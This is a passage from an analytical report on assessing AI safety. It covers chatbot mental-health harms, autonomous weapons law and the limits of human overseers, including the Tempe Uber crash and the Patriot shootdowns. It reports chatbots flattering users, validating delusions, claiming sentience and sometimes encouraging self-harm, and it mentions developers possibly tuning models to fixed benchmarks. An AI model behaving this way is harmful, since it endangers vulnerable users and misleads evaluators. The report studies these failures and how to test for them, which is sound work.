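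These figures count people in distress, many of whom may have had helpful conversations. Safety engineers would call this exposure. To estimate harm, an assessor would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly and how often a bad response makes things worse. OpenAI said that bad responses had fallen by 65% to 80% in ordinary use, but did not say how many remained. If ChatGPT mishandled 1% of the conversations with signs of suicidal planning, it would affect about 18,000 people a week at the current number of users.

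The rates are uncertain because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.05% even if nobody had psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The software can also miss people who are very ill but write nothing unusual. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

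### What the delusion studies found

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose relatives had reported it. One of the 19 died by suicide. A language model labelled each message for features such as delusional thinking, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

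The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they implied that they were sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages.

Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives both 17% and 33% for how often they encouraged violent thoughts, so the actual rate is unclear.

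These logs are good evidence that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions, but we can't tell from them how unusual the conversations were. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of healthy heavy users. GPT-4o, which produced most of the replies, might have given everyone equally flattering replies. Messages expressing romantic interest also tended to come before longer conversations. Romance may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to express romantic interest.

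*DelusionEval* used 589 excerpts from 18 of these people's conversations to test newer models. The researchers gave a model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another model to judge that reply. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 86.2% of their replies in the relevant excerpts. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6% and a version of Grok 4.20 in 70.0%.

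The comparison with the original chatbots exaggerates the improvement. The researchers had picked excerpts in which the original replies were bad, so a second attempt by the same model would probably look better. When they ran GPT-4o again, its rate was only 50.3%. The fairer measure of progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is the drop from 50.3% to 15.6%, which is still large. However, newer or bigger models were not reliably better, and every model tested showed some of the harmful behaviours.

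Another weakness of the test is that it discards each new reply after judging it, and the next item continues with what the original chatbot wrote. The test therefore can't show whether a model would have calmed the user down early on or made things much worse.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger group in less detail. It analyses 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs in 50 of those. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports, relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%, and four reports described a death by suicide.

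Nobody verified the reports, and people who contact a support group about chatbots already believe that a chatbot is to blame. Morrin and colleagues say their findings can't be used to estimate prevalence or prove causation. Some of the cases may also appear in the chat-log study, which recruited partly through the same group.

Even the finding that many users had no earlier illness is uncertain. The reports suggested a first mental illness in 44.9% of cases, but the clinicians often disagreed about this. Of the reports users wrote about themselves, 54.7% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of the reports by other people. Relatives may not have known about a diagnosis or thought to mention it.

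Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. The timing fits the sycophantic update, but that version was in use for less than a week, so it can't explain six months of cases by itself. The survey also opened in August 2025, so recent events would have been fresh in people's minds.

Medical records avoid some of these problems, because doctors write them for other reasons. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis seemed to have got worse through chatbot use. They classified 18 of these cases as worsening of existing symptoms and only three as new symptoms in a previously healthy person.

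The Vanderbilt figure and OpenAI's estimates measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues think they agree. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a single week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt figure covers more than three years and includes patients only if a clinician recorded that they used a chatbot. It is probably too low, since many clinicians would not have asked.

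### What happens in randomised trials

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes how the team randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The participants had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns related to eating disorders fell by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

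Users did better than people on the waiting list, but part of each reduction may have happened without the chatbot. People on a waiting list also know they are not being treated, which can make any treatment look better by comparison. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with another active treatment. For many people, though, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a US average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety per available provider.

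*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, found that students who used a well-being app reported more positive feelings than those who didn't. The paper suggests this may be partly because the app encouraged students to do things in the real world, such as thanking someone. A companion chatbot that keeps its users talking may have the opposite effect.

These results don't apply to general-purpose chatbots, which developers didn't design as therapy. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults talked with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions increased sadness at the end of conversations and the wish for AI companionship in future, but had no measurable effect on emotional health. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a more distant one, about one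 additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That pattern could be an early sign of dependence, but it is far from clinical addiction.

Such results are easy to misread, as a trial by MIT and OpenAI shows. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, while participants chose how long to talk. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

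All these trials are too small to detect rare harms. Suppose three people in 10,000 develop psychosis in a year. Among 2,028 people over four weeks, the expected number of cases is 2,028 × 0.0003 × 4/52, or about 0.05. Kirk and colleagues would probably have seen no cases even if their chatbot had doubled the risk.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

People may turn to chatbots because they are lonely or becoming ill. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* warns that heavy use may be an early sign of psychosis rather than a cause.

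Heavy chatbot use and psychosis could be very strongly correlated even if chatbots caused no psychosis. Suppose 1% of a million people are developing psychosis, and half of them become heavy chatbot users because they are isolated and sleep badly. Suppose only 5% of everyone else uses chatbots heavily. Then 5,000 of the 54,500 heavy users (9.2%) would have psychosis, compared with 5,000 of the other 945,500 people (0.5%). Heavy users would be about 17 times as likely to have psychosis.

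Following people over time helps, but doesn't settle whether a chatbot caused harm. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and followed up about a year later. Using the chatbot for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But someone whose marriage is failing might turn to a chatbot first and feel worse later, whatever the chatbot does. Only 439 people answered the second survey, and the statistical correction for those who dropped out depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

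Causation can also run in both directions. A person with early symptoms may seek out a chatbot that then makes the symptoms worse, which is roughly how Bergson and colleagues classified most of their cases. It would be wrong to blame the chatbot for the whole illness in such a case, or to dismiss its role because the user was already unwell.

A randomised trial could establish whether chatbots cause psychosis, but it would need about 550,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from three to four cases per 10,000 people a year at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.0003 + 0.0004) / 0.0001². It would also be unethical to give people a chatbot that the researchers expected to harm them.

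A chatbot company could avoid both difficulties by first giving a new safeguard, such as a version that challenges delusional beliefs more firmly, to a random half of consenting users. The others would keep their current version for a while. Researchers could then compare hospital admissions and suicide attempts in the two groups, using health records users had agreed to share. They should ask for consent before assigning anyone to a group, because the version users are assigned might otherwise affect who agrees.

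Such a trial would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of chatbot use itself. To measure the effect of use, researchers could ask a random half of heavy users to cut down. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial with a somewhat similar comparison, which randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. People with delusions about a chatbot might refuse to give it up, so a trial of reduced use could miss those at greatest risk. The safeguard trial is probably more useful in practice, since assessors usually have to choose between versions of a chatbot.

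Developers can fix obvious faults without waiting for such a trial. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user has failed even if the user is not harmed, just as a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus has failed even if no child is crossing.

### Testing before and after release

An assessor should begin with single messages, because these tests are easy to run and repeat. The tests can show whether a chatbot recognises an explicit mention of suicide or refuses to give dangerous instructions, and a chatbot that fails them isn't ready for the public. Neither these tests nor the AILuminate benchmark can detect gradual harm. Developers may also train their models to do well on a fixed set of questions.

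A refusal isn't always safe. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. There is little direct evidence that refusals harm chatbot users, but tests should still examine how a chatbot ends a conversation and whether it helps the user find support.

The next step is to simulate longer conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model play users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania. The simulated users wanted different things from the chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania and rose as the conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest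 average score, 1.02, and Grok 4 had the highest.

The test method may explain some of the rise. The simulated users were trying to provoke a harmful reply, and each conversation ended once they seemed to have succeeded, so the worst reply tended to come last. The conversations were also limited to ten exchanges, whereas Morrin notes that real harmful ones often run to hundreds over days or weeks. An assessor should use much longer simulations and add replays of real conversations, as in *DelusionEval*. The tests should also include the product's memory of earlier chats, which neither a fresh simulation nor a short replay captures.

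OpenAI says its models maintained "over 95% reliability" in difficult long conversations, but doesn't specify whether this refers to individual replies or whole conversations. The difference matters because if 5% of replies failed independently, 87% of 40-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

Clinicians should then grade a sample of the conversations, because an automated judge may reward replies that merely sound caring. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, for example, the share of bad replies fell from 73% with the previous version of GPT-5 to 8% with the new one. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found only 39% fewer bad replies. The comparisons used different older models, so they don't contradict each other, but the automated result alone would give too favorable an impression.

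Clinicians often disagree too. OpenAI's experts gave the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies, compared with the 50% expected from two people flipping coins. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings was only 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and the automated judge. Each reply therefore needs several graders. Even when graders agree, they are judging only the text, and as Morrin points out, two users can write similar things in very different states of mind. To find out how a conversation affects people, researchers have to ask them afterwards how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and how they slept.

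The last step is monitoring after release, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI recognised that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic after only a few days of real use. Companies should repeat the earlier tests before each update, even one meant to change only the chatbot's personality, and release updates gradually.

Automated monitoring produces many false alarms. In the 19 chat histories, the labelling software flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and human reviewers confirmed 82 of them. Among ordinary users, who express such thoughts far less often, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. A company also can't see what happens after a user closes the app. If someone stops chatting because he is in hospital, the company's data may look the same as if he had lost interest.

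Morrin therefore wants clinicians to report suspected cases, and patients to be able to donate their chat histories and link them to their health records. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask psychiatric patients about their use of AI. Asking would take little effort and would produce a count of cases that doesn't depend on what chatbot companies choose to publish.

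## Assessing autonomous weapons: force applied by machine

A weapon is meant to cause harm, so "safe" can only mean that it strikes lawful targets and nothing else. An assessor has to work out what the weapon might hit by mistake, and needs the law of war to determine what counts as a mistake.

The assessor also has to allow for an enemy who will try to make the weapon fail. An army may jam a drone's radio link, feed it false positions or set out decoy tanks. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software takes it for a military transport. A clean test record is weaker evidence of reliability for a weapon than for a self-driving car, because the enemy will look for weaknesses that the testers missed.

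### Target profiles and the range of autonomy

Someone who fires a guided missile usually picks the target, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon relies on a *target profile*, a general description of a type of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, explains the idea in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A profile might consist of the shape, heat signature and speed of a kind of military vehicle. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches the profile. The user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

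Autonomous weapons do not require AI. A simple landmine's target profile is enough weight on a pressure plate. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects, according to a press article in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a set of documents for teaching law.

| System | What people choose | What sensors and software determine | Autonomous? |
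|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | The particular target | Steering over the last stretch | No |
| Warship's gun against missiles | When to switch it on, and whether to cancel | Which missile to shoot, and when | Yes, in automatic mode |
| Harpy | The area and the type of radar | Which radar to hit, and when | Yes |
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Who or what sets it off, possibly years later | Yes |
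| Drone that searches with an image classifier | The area and the class of target | Which vehicle or person to hit, and when | Yes |

Israel's Iron Dome is one of the more sophisticated defensive systems. According to Buchan, it identifies an incoming object as a missile or mortar round and predicts whether the object will hit a populated area. It then works out when it can intercept the object without endangering people with falling debris, launches an interceptor, and adjusts the interceptor's path in flight.

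Governments can benefit from defining autonomy narrowly. The UK Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no fully autonomous weapons. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) think this definition served a political aim. They also criticise broad definitions, which, read strictly, could include combat dogs. In 2026 an expert group in Geneva agreed to define lethal autonomous weapons as those "capable of" attacks that result in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood warn that this could cover systems that attack only objects, since falling debris can kill people too. An assessor loses little by using a broad definition, because the profile, the area and the time matter as much for a mine as for a drone.

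In its 2025 paper, the ICRC said that armed forces generally used autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most were used in places without civilians, and almost all had an operator who could intervene. Mines were the exception, and the ICRC calls their humanitarian consequences unacceptable.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, which governs how people fight wars, sets three main tests for an attack.

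*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A classifier can largely make this judgment for tanks and warships, which are military by nature. It is much less useful for a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers, because the truck is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and an identical truck may be full of people fleeing.

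People are even harder to classify. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is still protected if he wants to sell them for personal gain, but not if he is helping the enemy. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious are also protected, but even a white flag is ambiguous. Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender.

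*Proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software could count the people near a target and estimate how far the blast would reach, but it could not easily estimate the military value of destroying a bridge, which depends on what both armies plan to do next. The commander has to make this comparison before activating an autonomous weapon, for every strike it might carry out.

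*Precaution* means doing everything feasible to spare civilians, including verifying targets, giving warnings where possible and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Software can help by aborting a strike when it detects a bus, or by disabling the weapon after an hour. The ICRC doesn't think such features are enough by themselves. The law may require a commander to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would let a person step in to spare civilians.

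The ICRC also argues that only people can reliably judge context. Better software may weaken this claim, since a model that can describe a scene in detail could probably recognise many surrenders. But it still couldn't determine why a man is stealing rifles, and commanders would remain responsible for any attack.

### Fifty fighters among 10,000 people

Suppose an armed drone searches a town of 10,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters. Its classifier correctly flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. It will flag about 48 fighters (50 × 0.95) and 100 civilians (9,950 × 0.01), so about two-thirds of the people it flags will be civilians.

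About 32% of the drone's flags are right, compared with 12% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. A nurse who receives a false sepsis alert can examine the patient and dismiss it, so a hospital can reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case. If the drone attacks everyone it flags, nobody can correct its false alarms afterwards. Missing a fighter can also lead to deaths, but the army may get another chance to find him. A weapon's designer should therefore accept many missed targets to avoid a false alarm.

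The calculation also has legal consequences. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. By the same reasoning, a commander who knew the drone's error rates could not lawfully use it in this town.

The next table shows how much better the classifier would have to be. The last column gives the number of civilians it would have to view in a test, without a false alarm, to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is no higher than the rate in the first column.

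| False alarms among civilians | Civilians flagged in the town | Share of flagged people who are fighters | Civilians needed in a flawless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 32% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 83% | 3,000 |
| 0.025% | 2 or 3 | 95% | 12,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 98% | 30,000 |

A test on 30,000 civilians is feasible, but they would have to resemble the people in the town, including farmers with tools on their shoulders and teenagers in surplus army jackets. The result would also stop being valid if fighters started dressing differently.

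The longer the drone searches, the more civilians it wrongly flags. If it checked everyone ten times and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of civilians at least once, which is about 950 people. In practice it would probably misjudge some of the same people repeatedly, so the number would fall between 100 and 950. Limiting how long a weapon is active therefore reduces the danger even if the classifier stays the same.

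Choosing different targets can reduce the risk of misidentification much further. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone-warfare analyst quoted in one of Rešlová's documents, points out that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in his backpack. A weapon that homes in on radar signals is unlikely to misidentify a civilian as a radar, though it can still kill civilians nearby.

### The weapons review

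Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. The United States and Israel conduct them, though neither has joined the protocol.

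The reviewer first decides whether Article 36 applies. It covers new weapons and new "means" and "methods" of warfare. Buchan thinks it also covers some decision-support systems, such as Israel's Lavender, which lists suspected fighters for analysts to check.

The reviewer then looks for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding laser weapons. If there is none, the reviewer asks whether the weapon, in its normal or expected use, would break a general rule, such as the prohibition on weapons that users can't direct at a specific military objective. Reviewers don't consider possible misuse, so they can miss hazards that an assessor of chatbots would try to include.

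A weapon that is lawful only in some circumstances can pass review with conditions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders. The reviewer can also ask for changes to the weapon, as *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes in its account of US practice.

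The duty to review begins when a state studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's or another government's.

Software makes several of these steps harder. Developers can't always explain why a neural network gives a certain output, so Buchan warns that good test results may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may not include examples from the place where the army will fight. Someone may also tamper with the software after the review.

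The hardest case is a weapon that keeps learning in use, because it may have changed between the review and the time it fires. The ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It also wants states to ban unpredictable weapons, and gives autonomous weapons that incorporate machine learning as an example. That example seems too broad, because if the developer trains a classifier once and then freezes it, the reviewer can at least test the same version that soldiers will use.

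Even a frozen classifier will need updates, and lawyers disagree about when an update requires another review. Buchan says a "material" change requires one. Making a drone smaller to save fuel wouldn't count, but letting defensive cyber software attack the enemy's networks would. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. The ICRC wants a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

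The ICRC's test is probably the most practical for classifiers. Retraining one to recognise a new tank may change how it classifies tractors, even though the weapon's purpose is the same. A sensible minimum would be to rerun every test after each such update and hold a full legal review if false alarms have risen in any category. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) recommends that test scenarios include the factors that matter in humanitarian law. For this weapon, the scenarios would include surrendering soldiers, civilian vehicles and a team of people trying to fool it.

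Governments usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely check any of this. An outside assessor may be able to ask only whether a review took place, which version it covered and what conditions it imposed.

### Evidence from the battlefield

Armed forces have used automatic air defences for decades, sometimes with fatal errors. In 2003, for example, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. It is much harder to establish whether a weapon has used AI to find and kill people without an operator's approval.

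The most famous case comes from Libya, where the UN-backed government began an offensive in March 2020 against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Some news outlets then suggested that weapons had hunted people autonomously for the first time.

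The evidence for that is thin. The panel documented that Turkey had transferred the Kargu-2 to Libya. But by writing "or", it left open which weapons had attacked the retreating troops, and it didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone without human control. The press article in Rešlová's collection quotes the panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but the panel used that phrase about the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

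Experts also read the report differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2s used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, thought the drone was capable of this but that nobody knew whether it had done so. He added that missiles and howitzers had been used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

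More recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where jamming gives both armies a reason to automate. A drone that can steer itself can still hit its target if it loses its radio link shortly before impact. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reports that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes growing use of AI-guided drones and discusses decoys as a defence against them.

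*Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda report co-written by the Ukrainian journalist Мартищенко, has a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Already without the operator." One speaker in it marvels that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away before he does, and that it guides the drone with a little square. This is good evidence of target recognition, but the square suggests that someone was still watching a screen. That person may have approved the target before the drone took over, which would make this terminal guidance.

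McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, sees a move toward full autonomy that includes Russia's V2U drone. That may well be right, but video of a strike usually can't show whether a person approved the target. As Kallenborn said, the Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. To settle the question, investigators would need the drone's software and logs. They would also need a reliable count of the civilians these drones hit, which does not exist.

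### The moral arguments

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to a perfectly accurate one. They argue that a person deserves to have another person decide whether to kill him, and that a weapon acting on sensor data treats him as an object. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, calls the way technology reduces people's value "digital dehumanisation". The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) cites Pope Leo XIV's warning that delegating decisions about force to machines undermines the basis for justifying any war.

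One reply is that death by artillery shell is no more dignified, and that people in a war zone probably care more about surviving. Campaigners can answer that a gunner at least chose to fire at that place at that moment, and can be asked why. That difference is real but smaller when the gunner fires at map coordinates and never sees who is there. Test results can't settle the disagreement, because it isn't about accuracy.

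The main argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer civilians. In a 2013 UN report that Rešlová reproduces, Christof Heyns sets out the view that these weapons should be compared with human soldiers, whose conduct "is not always a very high standard". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would keep a military robot within the law. Heyns adds that if robots did comply with the law better than soldiers, there might be an obligation to use them.

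The argument that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians resembles the case for robotaxis, but Waymo has 271 million miles of driving to support its claim. To make the same case for weapons, someone would have to compare how many civilians autonomous and human-controlled weapons hit per attack in similar conditions. Without that comparison, the claim is plausible for missile defence and largely speculative for weapons that seek out people. The ICRC argues in *Frequently asked questions* that military AI often increases the risks to civilians, and better data would help test that claim too.

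Greater accuracy might not reduce total civilian deaths. If a new weapon killed half as many civilians per strike but an army used it three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by 50%. An army could also get some of the benefit without autonomy, by using software like Arkin's only to block unlawful strikes that people order.

Other objections concern what happens when many countries have these weapons. The ICRC (2026) warns in a March position paper that they could escalate conflicts. Suppose two navies face each other with automatic defences switched on. If one system mistakes a patrol drone for an attack and fires, the other may fire back before either commander knows what happened. This could happen even if both systems worked as designed apart from that first mistake.

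These weapons may also spread easily. The Kargu-2 is essentially a consumer drone with a warhead, and it reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo. The UN panel thought a Harpy had probably reached Libya too. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog predicts that the worst harm will fall on the people least able to make such weapons or defend themselves against them.

Countries at war face strong pressure to use autonomous weapons anyway. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the problem as balancing survival, autonomy and ethics. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting". A country that expects to lose without autonomous drones is unlikely to give them up for the sake of its enemy's dignity, but it may accept limits that protect civilians and barely weaken its forces.

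### Meaningful human control

Many critics say people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. It rules out a weapon that roams a city for weeks choosing whom to attack, but it leaves unclear how much a commander must know, or whether a button that cancels the attack is enough.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* draws on a 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute, that describes three types of human control. People can limit the weapon, for instance by restricting its targets and how long it operates. They can control the surroundings by keeping civilians out of the area. They can also supervise the weapon and switch it off.

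The ICRC combines all three in its proposed rules. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on time, area and the number of strikes. A person should be able to intervene where feasible, and otherwise the weapon should destroy or disable itself. The ICRC (2026) asked states to start negotiating a treaty this year, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations in November.

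Supervision is the weakest of these controls when time is short. Grounded Curiosity argues that earlier human input can't replace control during use, and that armies may need to run autonomous weapons at human speed. A warship's gun can't run at human speed, because the crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Yet few people object to the gun, which fires at fast objects approaching a ship at sea and rarely has civilians in range.

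The case of the gun suggests that tight limits before activation can make up for weak supervision afterwards. It is less clear that close supervision can make up for loose limits. If a drone searches a town for fighters, an operator with a cancel button would have to recognise each of the 100 wrongly flagged civilians in time to stop the attack, using the same pictures that misled the software.

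## Deciding what a human overseer can do in each case

Putting a person in charge of a system doesn't guarantee that she can catch its mistakes. An assessor can check whether she can before anyone relies on her.

An overseer helps only if four conditions hold. She needs enough time to notice a mistake and act on it. She needs enough information, including some evidence that doesn't come from the system. She needs the authority to stop the system, with controls that do what she expects. And she needs a reason to disagree, which means knowing that the system can be wrong and that her employer wants her to act when it is. One missing condition can make the other three useless. A doctor with full records and the power to overrule the software will still approve nearly everything it recommends if her manager ranks her by speed.

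| Overseer | Time | Information | Authority | Reason to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in a test car | A few seconds, if already watching | Good, since she can see the road | Full | Weak after many uneventful trips |
| Remote assistant for a robotaxi | Enough once the car has stopped, too little before a collision | Camera views from the car | Can advise, but the software drives | Good, since the car has asked for help |
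| Doctor or official using decision support | Minutes, or seconds under a heavy caseload | A doctor can examine the patient, but an official may see only a score | Full on paper | Depends on what the employer rewards |
| Overseer of a chatbot | Usually nobody is watching | None during the conversation | None during the conversation | Does not arise |
| Operator of an autonomous weapon | Seconds to minutes | Often the same sensor data the weapon uses | An abort command, if the link works | Weak if training teaches trust |

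CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. Telling the overseer to be more careful addresses only the first cause.

### Tempe: a driver who had stopped watching

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes, reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

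| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, then holds back its response for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
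| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. When it finally recognised the emergency, stopping in time would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed it to use. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver instead, but the alert gave the driver only a fifth of a second's warning.

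According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The street was lit, nothing blocked the view of Uber's driver, and she had a steering wheel and a brake. But she had no reason to expect trouble, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. She was streaming a video and had spent 34% of her time in motion looking down.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its overseer less effective. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the driver-facing camera. The operator broke the company's rules, but a safety plan that depends on one person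 watching an uneventful road for hours should allow for lapses.

Uber later put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also let the software brake to make a crash less severe. The last change may matter most, because it makes the pedestrian's survival depend less on the driver.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire missiles automatically. Its crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People often cite both cases as examples of operators accepting a computer's mistake, which describes the first case fairly well.

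On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, killing both airmen. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

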